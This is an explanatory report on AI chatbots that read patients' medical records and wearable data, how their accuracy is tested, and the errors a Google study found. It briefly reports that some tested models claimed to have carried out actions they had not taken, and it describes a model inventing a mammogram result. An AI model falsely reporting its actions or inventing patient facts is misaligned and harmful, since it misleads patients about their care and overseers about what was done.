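# AI chatbots that read patients' medical records and wearable data: accuracy, misdiagnosis and evidence from patients

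## What the tools are and what data they read

Since January 2026, several of the largest American technology companies have released chatbots that patients can connect to their medical records, watches and health apps. A patient can ask what a blood test result means, for instance, or whether a new drug could explain a month of bad sleep, and the chatbot uses that patient's history to answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all offer a version in the United States, generally to help people understand their health and prepare for appointments rather than to replace a doctor.

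One of these tools can give a wrong answer because the model reasons badly, or because it reasons well from data that were incomplete, old or mislabeled when they reached it. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the data get to the model.

All these tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. An LLM learns about cholesterol in general from its training, but normally not about a particular patient's cholesterol, so the software around it has to fetch that patient's data and supply them with the question. The text and data supplied with the question are called the model's context.

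These chatbots read personal health records and data from connected devices. A personal health record is a copy of a person's medical history that the person controls and can share. It usually comes from the electronic records of hospitals and clinics, and includes diagnoses, medication lists, lab results and visit notes. Connected devices, such as watches, rings and glucose sensors, produce measurements and estimates. These mostly reach the chatbot through a health data store on the phone, which is Apple Health on an iPhone and Health Connect on Android.

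An answer is grounded if the patient's data support what it states about the patient. Makers use the word more loosely. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Priyanka Agarwal, head of the records company HealthEx, promising responses "grounded in your health history, not generic advice". But connecting a patient's records to a chatbot does not guarantee that any particular answer is grounded.

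### One question, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) includes the sample question "How's my cholesterol trending?" Suppose a woman asks whether her cholesterol has improved. In 2023, when she lived in another city, her LDL cholesterol, the kind doctors usually want to bring down, was 162 milligrams per deciliter. A doctor there prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers it. Her present clinic measured 118 in 2025 and 150 in October 2026. She stopped taking the statin in the spring and has not told the clinic. A good answer would be that her cholesterol fell a long way and has since risen most of the way back, probably because she stopped taking the statin.

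Users first have to give permission for ChatGPT to use their data. When OpenAI opened its health tool to the wider US public in July, ChatGPT asked before each use of connected data unless the user chose to always allow it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of November, the default had become "Allow low-risk actions", according to the tool's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. That setting is one step more permissive than "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT will presumably now often read the data without asking. OpenAI also changed its rule on training. In July it ruled out training its models on any conversation that used connected data, but the help page now says this depends on the user's general settings.

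Users who connect Apple Health or Health Connect also choose which kinds of data to share, and the chatbot doesn't receive the rest. According to Apple's *Health App & Privacy*, other companies' apps may not be able to access certain data types at all.

A patient can import her records by finding her clinic in the chatbot's list and signing in to its patient portal, the website where patients see their results. An intermediary can also collect them. HealthEx supplies records to Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's Muse, while OpenAI and Google have used b.well. According to Fierce Healthcare, HealthEx checks a patient's identity, obtains consent and then retrieves records without a separate login for every portal. It relies on the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a federal scheme under which American health organizations exchange records. HLTH (2026) describes a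 second channel, the standard data interfaces through which providers let patients' apps fetch records.

Much of a patient's record can be missing. HealthEx's network includes more than 50,000 US provider organizations but, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, it doesn't cover every one in the country. If the woman's old clinic is outside the network, the chatbot sees only the 118 and the 150, not the earlier 162, and can only answer that her cholesterol has got worse. That is true, but without the first figure nobody can see that 150 is close to her untreated level.

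Her current clinic might have the old result as a scanned page that the previous doctor faxed over. Because a scan is an image, a search through the list of lab results won't find the value unless software has read the page and filed it. OpenAI lists PDFs and medical notes among the places where health information is scattered, and it lets users upload files themselves, which helps a patient who knows the page exists.

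Google tells users that its app can take up to a day to confirm their records, and that they must sign in again when the link to a provider expires. If the woman's link expired in September, the chatbot would not receive her October result. It would compare 162 with 118 and tell her that she had improved.

The woman's medication list still includes the statin she stopped taking. OpenAI warns users about almost exactly this case, saying that connected information may not be complete or current and that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. It advises people to tell ChatGPT when something changes and to check important details against the original source. During setup, users review their conditions and medications and can remove what no longer applies, but this changes only the profile inside ChatGPT, and the clinic's own list stays wrong. A chatbot working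 from the uncorrected list might tell the woman that her cholesterol has risen despite the statin and suggest that she ask about a stronger dose. That suggestion would make sense if she were still taking the drug, so the error would be hard for her to catch if she did not think to mention that she had stopped.

The third step is to select which parts of the record the model reads for each question, since a record can run to hundreds of pages. Claude's method is the easiest to inspect because Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists the nine requests Claude can send, including requests for lab results, medications and conditions, and a general search. Kahn reports that, to protect privacy, Claude requests only the categories most likely to bear on the question, and can ask the user whether to look further back when relevance is unclear. This selection can leave out relevant information. For example,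 a request for lab results alone returns three cholesterol values but not any statin the patient takes. Anthropic also warns that it does not control the tools outside developers offer through such connections and cannot verify that they will work as intended.

Some products limit data by date instead. According to Meta's *How to connect and use fitness apps with AI glasses*, the company gets access to the last 30 days of data when a user connects fitness apps to its AI glasses. That is enough to discuss a recent run but not to answer a question about the past year. ChatGPT may also fail to use connected data when the user expects it to. OpenAI suggests typing "@Health" in the message to make ChatGPT more likely to use the data.

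The remaining data goes into the model's context, along with the question, the conversation so far and any facts the tool has saved about the user from earlier chats. The model writes its answer from this context and its general training. If the context contains two cholesterol results, little in it shows whether the patient has had two tests or ten, unless the software adds a note about missing sources. The model may also add something to its answer that no record contains, an error known as confabulation.

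Wearable data lose further detail because makers of watches and rings reduce their readings to proprietary scores. OpenAI cautions that some of these scores may not transfer. For example, an app may not share a sleep score or may calculate it differently. Even measures that sound standard can differ between companies. When Google's health app began sending data to Apple Health in August 2026, it left out heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. Droid Life (2026) reported that the two companies compute it with different formulas, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Someone who changes watches may therefore see a jump in a measure that comes from the new formula rather than from a change in their heart.

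### The main products

Amazon started earliest. It tested its assistant, Health AI, from early 2025 and released it in January 2026 to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). In March it began offering the tool on its main shopping site and app. Amazon described a gradual rollout, with a sign-up page and the goal of reaching all US customers soon, although The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) reported a complete opening. Users need neither a Prime subscription nor a One Medical membership.

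With the user's consent, Amazon's Health AI draws medical history, medications, lab results and clinical notes from the nationwide system through which providers exchange records. It can also use relevant Amazon purchases, such as vitamins or a blood pressure monitor. Unlike the others, Amazon has its own clinicians. The assistant can connect a user with a One Medical provider by message, video or appointment, and send that provider a prescription renewal request.

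On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT with its own memory. At first, only a small group could use it while others joined a waitlist, and users could connect medical records only in the US, as Goldman (2026) also reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*. People with access held more than 70% of their ChatGPT health conversations outside this space.

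On 23 July, OpenAI released a version called Health in ChatGPT across the US, for adults on free and paid plans, on the web and on iPhones. It lets the model use connected data in any conversation. A food allergy can now affect a restaurant suggestion, so medical data, whether or not it is correct, can enter answers the user never thought of as medical. By the end of November, OpenAI had added Android, Health Connect and its desktop app, and ChatGPT could send updates unasked, for example when new records arrived. The tool is still limited to the US. Parents can switch it off for linked teenagers' accounts, which implies that some teenagers now have it.

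Anthropic followed OpenAI within days, on 11 January. US subscribers on its paid Pro and Max plans could connect Claude to their medical records through HealthEx and to their lab tests through Function, a company that arranges blood tests and helps customers interpret them. Links to Apple Health and Health Connect were released as a public trial version (beta). MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) dates the Apple Health link to the week of 22 January. Claude can consult the patient's record alongside any other sources the user has connected, and Anthropic built no separate health product.

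Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health on 12 March. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) listed its data sources as more than 50 wearable devices, hospital records through HealthEx and lab results from Function. Copilot Health is now in preview for US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium. It works on the web, Windows and iPhones but not yet on Android. It reads connected records and device data when a conversation or a suggestion needs them. It does not store that data, but it does store the conversations and a short health profile. ChatGPT syncs the data to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI deletes it within 30 days after the user disconnects the source.

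Google has also added medical records to its app for wearable devices. On 7 May it announced that the Fitbit app would become the Google Health app, with the change reaching users from 19 May. Helgren's *A new era for your wellness* (2026) explains that US users can add their medical records to the app, and that the Google Health Coach, a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model, can summarize them. The records come from b.well, according to the Medicare website's listing of the app. Anyone with the app can view the data, but the Coach requires a Premium subscription, which costs $9.99 a month according to TechRepublic's *Google Rebrands Fitbit App as 'Google Health' in Major AI Wellness Push*. Google warns in a footnote, much as OpenAI does, that the stored records "may not be comprehensive or accurate".

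Meta is the latest company to enter this field. On 8 September, HealthEx launched a health record connector for Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Pennic, 2026) describes Muse searching doctors' notes and discharge summaries for unfinished tasks, such as a referral that nobody scheduled. Muse must show the user its plan before it acts. US users choose which health systems to include, and they can identify missing sources in HealthEx's web app, which addresses the problem faced by the woman whose old clinic dropped out.

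### Neighboring tools

Online symptom checkers are much older than chatbots connected to medical records. In a classic symptom checker, the user picks symptoms from a list, answers a fixed series of questions and gets back possible causes or advice on where to seek care. It uses only what the user enters. A connected chatbot accepts free text and can also use information from the record, such as an asthma diagnosis that the user did not think to mention.

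Companies that supply software to hospitals are also building chatbots for patients. Epic, whose MyChart portal many American patients already use, announced one called Emmie in August 2025. Rock Health's *Epic goes APE (Art, Penny, and Emmie)* describes Emmie as built into the portal, so patients don't have to send their records to another company.

Tools for clinicians are easy to confuse with those for patients because their names are similar. ChatGPT for Healthcare is a separate OpenAI product for medical organizations, and clinicians have been able to use it to query patients' charts since September 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Claude for Healthcare is Anthropic's product for hospitals and insurers, though the company announced its patient connections on the same day. Even though the task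 may be nearly identical, good results with clinicians do not show that patients will get good results too. A doctor has the training to recognize a doubtful summary and can check it against the full chart.

The distinction between a connected chatbot and an ordinary one is less clear, because the same product can be either. ChatGPT and Amazon's Health AI both answer health questions from people who haven't connected any data, in which case the context contains only what the person types or uploads. A study that puts typed questions to ChatGPT tests the model's medical knowledge and reasoning, but not the fetching and selecting of records, which is where the woman's 162 got lost.

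## How the accuracy of a health answer is measured

Suppose the woman who stopped taking her statin asks again about her cholesterol, and the chatbot answers: "Your LDL is 150, up from 118 last year, even though you take a statin. A higher dose usually lowers LDL further, so bring this up at your next routine appointment." Whether this answer is accurate depends on what "accurate" means.

The answer is correct that higher doses of a statin lower LDL further, but its statement about the patient is false because she no longer takes the drug. It also omits her reading of 162 from before treatment. Its advice on urgency is reasonable, as a result like this can normally wait for a routine visit. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether she will understand it. If she decides to take two of her leftover tablets a day, the answer has failed, even though it included advice to see a doctor.

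Most tests measure only some of these properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their makers, scores answers about long medical records separately for accuracy and completeness. In its *All evaluations*, the best accuracy score is 98.9%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and the best completeness score is 64.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. So the best models rarely contradict the record, but they often leave out something that belongs in the answer. A single overall score can hide this difference. The firm's combined health ranking, the *Healthcare & Medical Index*, gives the medical records test a weight of 15%, against 25% for medical and health knowledge.

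### Exam questions and written cases

The simplest tests use exam questions. MedQA, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The score is the share of questions the model gets right, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLMs have approached or exceeded expert performance on such questions.

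A high exam score shows that a model knows a lot of medicine. But unlike a patient, an exam question provides all the facts needed to answer it and includes the right answer among the options. Researchers also disagree about whether forcing a model to pick from fixed answers gives a fair picture of its advice on urgency. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, treat exam scores as an early signal that measures recall better than usefulness. They also warn of contamination. If a model's training text includes a published exam, the score partly measures memory, and developers often don't disclose that text.

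A vignette is an invented, written patient case with an agreed correct answer, such as a diagnosis or a level of urgency. Researchers can change one detail, such as the patient's age, and see whether the advice changes as it should. The main weakness of vignettes is that the writer has already chosen the relevant facts and stated them clearly, which real patients have to do themselves. Vignettes also tend to resemble textbook examples, whereas real symptoms are often ambiguous. If researchers use real cases instead, later events in the notes can give away the answer. For example, if the notes mention antibiotics, the model can guess that the patient had an infection.

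An accuracy percentage can mislead. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes, where a model that always answers "no" would be 95% accurate but miss every case. LLMs can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so careful tests run each case more than once.

### Rubrics written by physicians

Most health questions have no single correct answer. Some tests therefore use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or should not do, each worth a number of points. The best-known is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 realistic conversations and, according to The Decoder, about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The points can be positive or negative (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Another AI model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets.

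Here is an invented rubric for the cholesterol question, applied to the answer above.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she still takes the statin | +8 | No |
| Advises her to discuss the result at a routine appointment | +5 | Yes |
| Compares the result with the one from before treatment | +4 | No |
| Gives the two latest results correctly | +3 | Yes |
| Suggests a higher dose without checking that she takes the drug | −6 | Yes |

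An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. If an answer meets criteria worth 5, 3 and −6 points, and 20 positive points are available, it earns 2 out of 20, or 10 on a scale of 100. Without the penalty it would score 40, so the result depends heavily on how physicians weight each criterion. The model's overall score is the average across all conversations. A model that scores 60 may have lost points for dangerous errors or for minor omissions, so the score does not mean that 40% of its answers were wrong.

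Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. If *s* is the raw score between 0 and 1 and *ℓ* is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is *s* − *c*(*ℓ* − 2,000), where *c* is a constant that differs between versions of the test. Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points and shorter ones gain points. The adjustment can be large enough to change which model scores higher. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores and average answer lengths for a medical model, KMed-31B, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations. KMed-31B's adjusted score was 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 41. Undoing the adjustment gives raw scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

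OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives these length-adjusted scores. OpenAI corrected the GPT-6 Astra figures later that month because it had misconfigured the first tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

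HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, and the models score almost the same on it. OpenAI believes the main HealthBench is also approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

That recommendation makes sense for comparing models, but HealthBench Professional tests a different task, because its 525 cases are conversations with clinicians, not patients (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Yet when OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT to the public in July, it named only one test, HealthBench Professional, as evidence that its newer models had improved. The company also said that physicians had extensively tested the tool with connected health data, but its announcement included no results from those tests.

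OpenAI designed HealthBench, and a GPT model scores the answers. The test is public, so others can check the company's results, and outside programmers have made their own version, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*. But different testers can get quite different scores. KMed-31B's developers measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.2 on HealthBench Hard, while OpenAI reported 33.1. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's table. Different settings or a different automatic rater could explain it, and either would be a good reason not to compare scores from different reports.

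OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors directly. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above those from the physicians. The panel also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss warning signs or fail to ask for more context. This is stronger evidence than a rubric score because physicians compared the model's answers with those of other physicians. But doctors rarely treat patients by writing one reply to a conversation they took no part in, and here too the company evaluated its own product.

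In the same post, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses with at least one suspected factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, according to automatic monitoring of real conversations. It did not give the share itself, so readers can't tell how common these errors were before or after the drop.

### Google's SHARP framework

HealthBench has fixed questions, whereas Google's SHARP framework is a procedure for testing a product during development. SHARP stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. Google's researchers designed it for health and wellness apps, where users usually act on an answer without a clinician checking it first.

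Measuring accuracy separately from personalization is useful when a chatbot can read a patient's own data. A chatbot that tells someone who sleeps badly that adults need at least seven hours a night gives an accurate answer, but it doesn't use the months of readings from the person's watch.

*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which developers first set goals, collect realistic questions and write guidelines for human raters. Generalists, clinical specialists and automatic raters then score the answers, and testers try to provoke harmful ones. After that, the developers release the product in stages and use what they learn from users to improve both the product and the tests.

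Google applied SHARP to Insights explorer, an experimental Fitbit chatbot that answered questions about sleep, activity and heart data. More than 13,000 consenting users got access in stages between October 2024 and February 2025. Their use exposed problems that had not appeared in initial testing. For example, people asked for things the system had no data for. In the expanded version, the chatbot explained why it could not answer such questions and suggested what it could do instead.

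SHARP produces no common score, so nobody can use it to rank Google's chatbot against ChatGPT. Google also tested its own product, Insights explorer, which it did not intend to give medical advice or diagnoses. The results are limited evidence of how well a chatbot handles hospital records. A separate Google study, which compared answers with and without a person's records, provides more direct evidence.

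### Simulated patients

Vignettes and HealthBench conversations fix the patient's words in advance. In a test with a simulated patient, a second AI model plays the patient and replies to whatever the tested model writes, so a symptom such as chest pain may never come up if the tested model doesn't ask about it.

Amazon's health AI team built PatientAgentBench on this principle. Each simulated patient has an invented medical record, a personality and a goal, such as renewing a prescription. The model being tested has 15 software tools for managing appointments, prescriptions, video visits and the patient's profile. Automatic raters then score the conversation from 1 to 5 in six areas, including clinical safety and triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care and where). They use 102 criteria that apply to every case.

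Vatanparvar and colleagues illustrate the approach with two hypothetical assistants that would both get full marks on a test that checked only whether they booked an appointment correctly. The first books it without finding out how serious the problem is. The second asks about symptoms, notices a risk from the patient's medications and arranges an urgent video visit.

The team tested ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios. Their results differed most on triage, where pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Models often carried out an administrative request without first checking for a medical problem. The best models failed in 1–3% of cases on clinical safety and the correct use of tools, while the weakest failed often and sometimes reported actions they had not taken. The best overall score was 4.25 out of 5.

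These figures, including the 12% failure rate on triage, don't show how often real patients get poor advice. The patients and their records were synthetic, although clinicians assessed how realistic they were. A simulated patient may also answer questions more clearly and patiently than someone who is frightened or in pain. McKinney and colleagues note that simulated users typically need their own validation, and other research has found that benchmark scores do not predict how well real people do with a chatbot. Amazon also tested general models with a shared basic setup, so the results don't measure its own Health AI. The company has released the framework so that others can repeat the tests.

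### What tests of personal data cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set way of scoring them. In November 2026, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar of Texas A&M University published *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, a review of benchmarks that use people's own tracked health data, such as watch readings or a food diary. They started from 5,734 papers, found only eight suitable benchmarks, and analyzed 53,587 tasks from them.

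Three of the eight concern diabetes or readings from glucose sensors. The others cover wearable data, lifestyle data, health coaching, mixed personal data and, in HealthBench, health in general. HealthBench barely qualifies, because few of its 5,000 conversations involve data the person has tracked. Other researchers can reuse only four of the eight to test new systems, and the tasks in one of those four are not public.

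Keeping track of one's health involves deciding what to measure, collecting the data, combining sources, interpreting them and acting on the result. Most of the tasks test the analysis of data, typically by asking how some measure changed over time, and give the other stages little attention. The reviewers also criticize unrealistic assumptions and the lack of tests that cover the whole process. Such tests matter because a problem at an early stage affects everything after it. If a man takes his watch off whenever he feels ill, a model can calculate his average heart rate correctly from the recorded data and still give him a false picture of his month.

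The review excluded clinical tasks such as diagnosis and treatment planning, so it does not cover tests that use medical records for those purposes. The researchers also used an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to screen papers and sort many of the tasks. They checked samples by hand and found it 85–90% accurate at sorting, which seems good enough to support their broad conclusions but not precise counts.

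### Automatic raters

HealthBench, SHARP and PatientAgentBench all use automatic raters, mainly because human experts are slow and expensive. If a physician needed 30 seconds to check each of HealthBench's 48,000 criteria, testing one model once would take 400 hours. Developers test new versions constantly, and few could pay physicians to check each one. Automatic raters can also keep monitoring a product after its release.

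Researchers check an automatic rater by having clinicians score a sample of the same answers and comparing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such raters. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, the rater agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was generally higher on narrow questions with clear criteria than on more subjective ones, such as the quality of mental health counseling.

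These percentages overstate how well raters agree, because two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one of the reviewed studies, the rater agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59, which implies that they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

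The same caution applies to PatientAgentBench, whose automatic raters reached 79–93% "adjacent" agreement with clinicians. Adjacent agreement normally counts two scores as matching if they are no more than one point apart. On a five-point scale, two raters choosing at random would agree this closely 52% of the time. Still, the automatic raters agreed with the clinicians at least as often as the clinicians agreed with one another.

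Because experts disagree, it is also hard to say what the rater should match. Li and colleagues describe a rater that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

Automatic raters have known biases. They may give higher scores to longer answers, to the first of two answers, or to fluent writing with weak reasoning. They can also report flaws that aren't there. A rater may also give higher scores to answers from related models, which is perhaps the most serious problem when companies test their own products. Related models tend to have similar gaps in their knowledge, so the rater can miss the errors that the tested model makes. When a GPT model scores other GPT models on HealthBench, this bias could raise their scores.

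Researchers can reduce these problems by changing the order of answers, hiding which model wrote them, adjusting for length and combining several raters. McKinney and colleagues recommend using a rater from a different model family and having people review a sample. These steps don't help when the rater lacks the information needed to judge an answer.

An automatic rater can catch confabulations by splitting an answer into separate statements and comparing each with the patient's record. In one study of hospital summaries, such a rater agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. But this method can miss errors that come from the record itself. The woman's clinic still lists a statin she no longer takes, so the rater would mark the chatbot's statement that she takes one as correct.

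## Reading a medical record: facts, dates and gaps

In May 2026, Sayres, Chen and colleagues at Google published a test of whether a patient's medical record improves a chatbot's answers, *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*. They matched 2,257 health questions to 1,945 real American records without identifying details. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, answered every question three times: with no record, with a summary of the patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses and medications (averaging 269 words), and with the full clinical notes (averaging nearly 13,000 words).

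The team took 885 of the questions, such as "Is snoring unhealthy?", from web searches, and an AI model paired each with a plausible record. Another 516 were common chatbot questions that a model filled in with details from a record. The other 856 came from nurses' notes of phone calls, so each question and its record belong to the same patient.

Clinicians in the US and UK rated the answers to 95 of the questions, and an automatic rater scored the answers to every question. Both used Google's SHARP framework and had access to the full record, whichever version the model had received. The helpfulness scale runs from −1 (not at all helpful) through 0 (moderately helpful) to 1 (extremely helpful).

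| Average helpfulness | No record | Summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Automatic rater, same 95 questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Automatic rater, all 2,257 questions | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The clinicians' average rating rose from a little above "moderately helpful" to about "very helpful" when the model had a record. For example, a woman asked how to stop feeling dizzy. Without her record, the model advised her to sit down, drink water and move slowly, and its list of emergency signs left out bleeding. With the summary, which showed that she was 13 weeks pregnant with a threatened miscarriage, it told her to contact her obstetrician immediately, or to go to the emergency room if the dizziness came with heavier bleeding.

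Part of the gain comes from how the study defined helpfulness. The rating scale assigned a low score to any answer that was safe but entirely generic, and without a record the model could give little else. No patients rated the answers, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the same difference. The model got detailed writing instructions only when it had a record, but these explain little of the gain, since adding similar instructions to the version without a record raised the automatic score only from 0.18 to 0.26.

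The clinicians saw no benefit from the full notes over the summary, since the difference between 0.53 and 0.49 is well within chance. The automatic rater scored the full notes higher, so a developer who relied on it alone would conclude that sending the whole record is worthwhile. The clinicians' scores suggest that people who type in their age, conditions and medications may get most of the benefit without connecting any records. This doesn't apply to questions about a particular test result, because a short summary usually won't include it.

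Clinicians found no significant gain in accuracy, perhaps because answers given without a record already averaged 0.92 out of 1 for agreement with medical consensus. Sayres and colleagues report no significant gain in safety either, but their table shows that clinicians thought harm was less likely from the full-notes answers than from those without a record (p = 0.03). The other two safety measures showed no reliable difference. With only 95 questions, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

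The automatic rater also gave higher safety scores than the clinicians did, rating all 95 full-notes answers harmless. The clinicians' average was 0.82, the score they would have given if they had rated about one answer in seven "potentially harmful" and the rest harmless. The error rates below also come from an automatic rater, which is a reason for caution about them.

### How the model misread records

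To study errors in more detail, the team wrote a second rubric with 16 axes in five groups: fidelity to the record, robustness to flawed data, usefulness, safety and equity. One axis is whether the answer points out relevant gaps in the data. An automatic rater applied the rubric to every answer that used a record. No axis had a failure rate above 6.4% for any of the three sources of questions.

The most common errors were timing errors, in which the model treats old information as current or miscalculates how much time has passed. Sayres and colleagues report them in 2.79% of answers based on summaries and 5.74% of answers based on full notes. The counts they give, 69 and 162, would be 3.1% and 7.2% of 2,257 answers, so the exact rates are unclear. By either measure, timing errors at least doubled with the full notes, presumably because these contain many more dated events for the model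 to confuse.

Real users might see more of these errors than the team found. When the team filled in the common chatbot questions, it discarded any that did not fit the patient's timeline, such as a question that assumed the patient was still taking a drug they had stopped. Real patients can get such details wrong, and a model that accepts the mistake will give a wrong answer.

In one of the study's examples, a patient asked in November about the results of a culture, a lab test for bacteria, taken the previous Saturday. The model correctly answered that the results weren't in the record. But it took an abscess from August to be the reason for the test and told the patient that treatment was still under way, although the patient would have finished the antibiotics for that abscess months earlier.

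A chatbot can also quote the record correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. The entries below come from another patient's record, with the dates changed to protect her identity.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | Her cardiologist plans a heart tracing (EKG) for a follow-up in September |
| Late May | A hospital treats her broken hip and replaces her blood pressure drugs, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, with metoprolol and losartan |
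| 3 June and 1 July | Clinic notes show her back on her original drugs, amlodipine and a combination of irbesartan and hydrochlorothiazide |
| 20 July | She asks whether she needs blood tests before the September appointment |

The model quoted the March plan and the May drug change correctly but missed the June and July notes. It advised her to ask the cardiologist's office about new blood tests because of "the addition of Metoprolol and Losartan", drugs she no longer took. Asking would do no harm. The danger is that she might conclude she should be taking losartan as well as irbesartan, which would mean taking two drugs of the same class.

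Checking each statement against the notes could pass this answer, because the May change is in the notes. The check would also need to look for later entries that replace that change.

Other models make timing errors. In *ESL-Bench* (2026), a test that uses invented health histories, GPT-5.2 used the wrong dates when asked for an average over the two weeks before an event. *ESL-Bench* found that such errors were systematic among models using software tools.

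In Google's study, the model invented facts less often than it made timing errors, but the inventions could do more damage. A woman asked for her mammogram results when the model had only the summary, which contained none. The model invented a negative result from a screening three days earlier and a ten-year cancer risk of 2.1%, which it called below average for her age. Her full notes showed that her mammogram was overdue and that her sister had developed breast cancer at 43. When the model had those notes, it told her that it had no results and that she should schedule the test. A woman who believed the invented answer might have put off a test she needed.

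For questions from phone calls, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 3.3% with the summary to 1.8% with the full notes, but timing errors became more common. For the other questions, the rate of unsupported answers hardly changed.

In its ungrounded answers, the model also misplaced real facts, sometimes assigning a relative's illness to the patient. This could easily happen with one of the study's summaries, which lists "Stroke (Mother)" among an 88-year-old woman's own past conditions. In an answer to another patient, the model dated the findings of a June 2023 ultrasound to June 2019.

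Some errors were simple arithmetic. One record listed two 150-milligram tablets twice a day, and the model calculated the daily total as 1,200 milligrams instead of 600. The drug's name was missing from the record, and the model's response suggested that 1,200 milligrams was typical of certain seizure drugs, such as oxcarbazepine. Its explanation of the patient's illness included a warning that such drugs can lower sodium and so trigger more seizures.

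Records also contain contradictions, which the model sometimes missed. One woman's record put her at nearly 11 weeks of pregnancy on 1 January but only about 9 weeks on 24 January. When she asked on 11 February whether she could take sinus medication, she was about 17 weeks pregnant according to the first entry, or about 11 according to the second. The model gave 18 to 19 weeks, which fits neither, and did not mention the conflict. In other cases it accepted physically impossible changes in height or weight.

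Missing information is harder to spot than contradictory information. The model sometimes made recommendations without detecting that the record lacked an allergy history or an important recent test. An empty allergy list can mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked about them.

Having a record can also narrow the model's answers. When one patient asked about treating skin redness, the model's answer covered only hand dermatitis, lymphedema (swelling from fluid build-up) and allergic reactions, all based on the patient's summary. A clinician rated the answer as potentially harmful because it ignored other causes and did not explicitly tell the patient to see a doctor for a diagnosis. When another patient asked about care after a skin biopsy, the model treated the question as being about a biopsy from three years earlier. The clinicians thought a newer biopsy was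 more likely because the record contained later visits.

At other times the model's answers included the right facts but did not connect them. For a patient with possible bronchitis, the model listed a history of blood clots and use of a combined contraceptive pill as separate reasons to see a doctor in person. That pill raises the risk of clots, and the clinicians thought the answer should have pointed out the problem of taking it after a previous clot. Another patient had given up physical therapy because of the cost, and the model recommended it without mentioning this.

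### Self-critique as a repair

Sayres and colleagues also tested whether software could correct such errors automatically. In their self-critique loop, the automatic rater uses the rubric to check each answer against the record. If it flags a problem, another AI agent, the critic, revises the answer, and the rater scores it again. This table shows how many full-notes answers the rater flagged before and after the loop.

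| Problem | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing errors | 162 | 4 | −98% |
| Conflicts in the data not pointed out | 66 | 10 | −85% |
| Facts without support in the record | 57 | 23 | −60% |
| Missing data not noticed | 23 | 6 | −74% |
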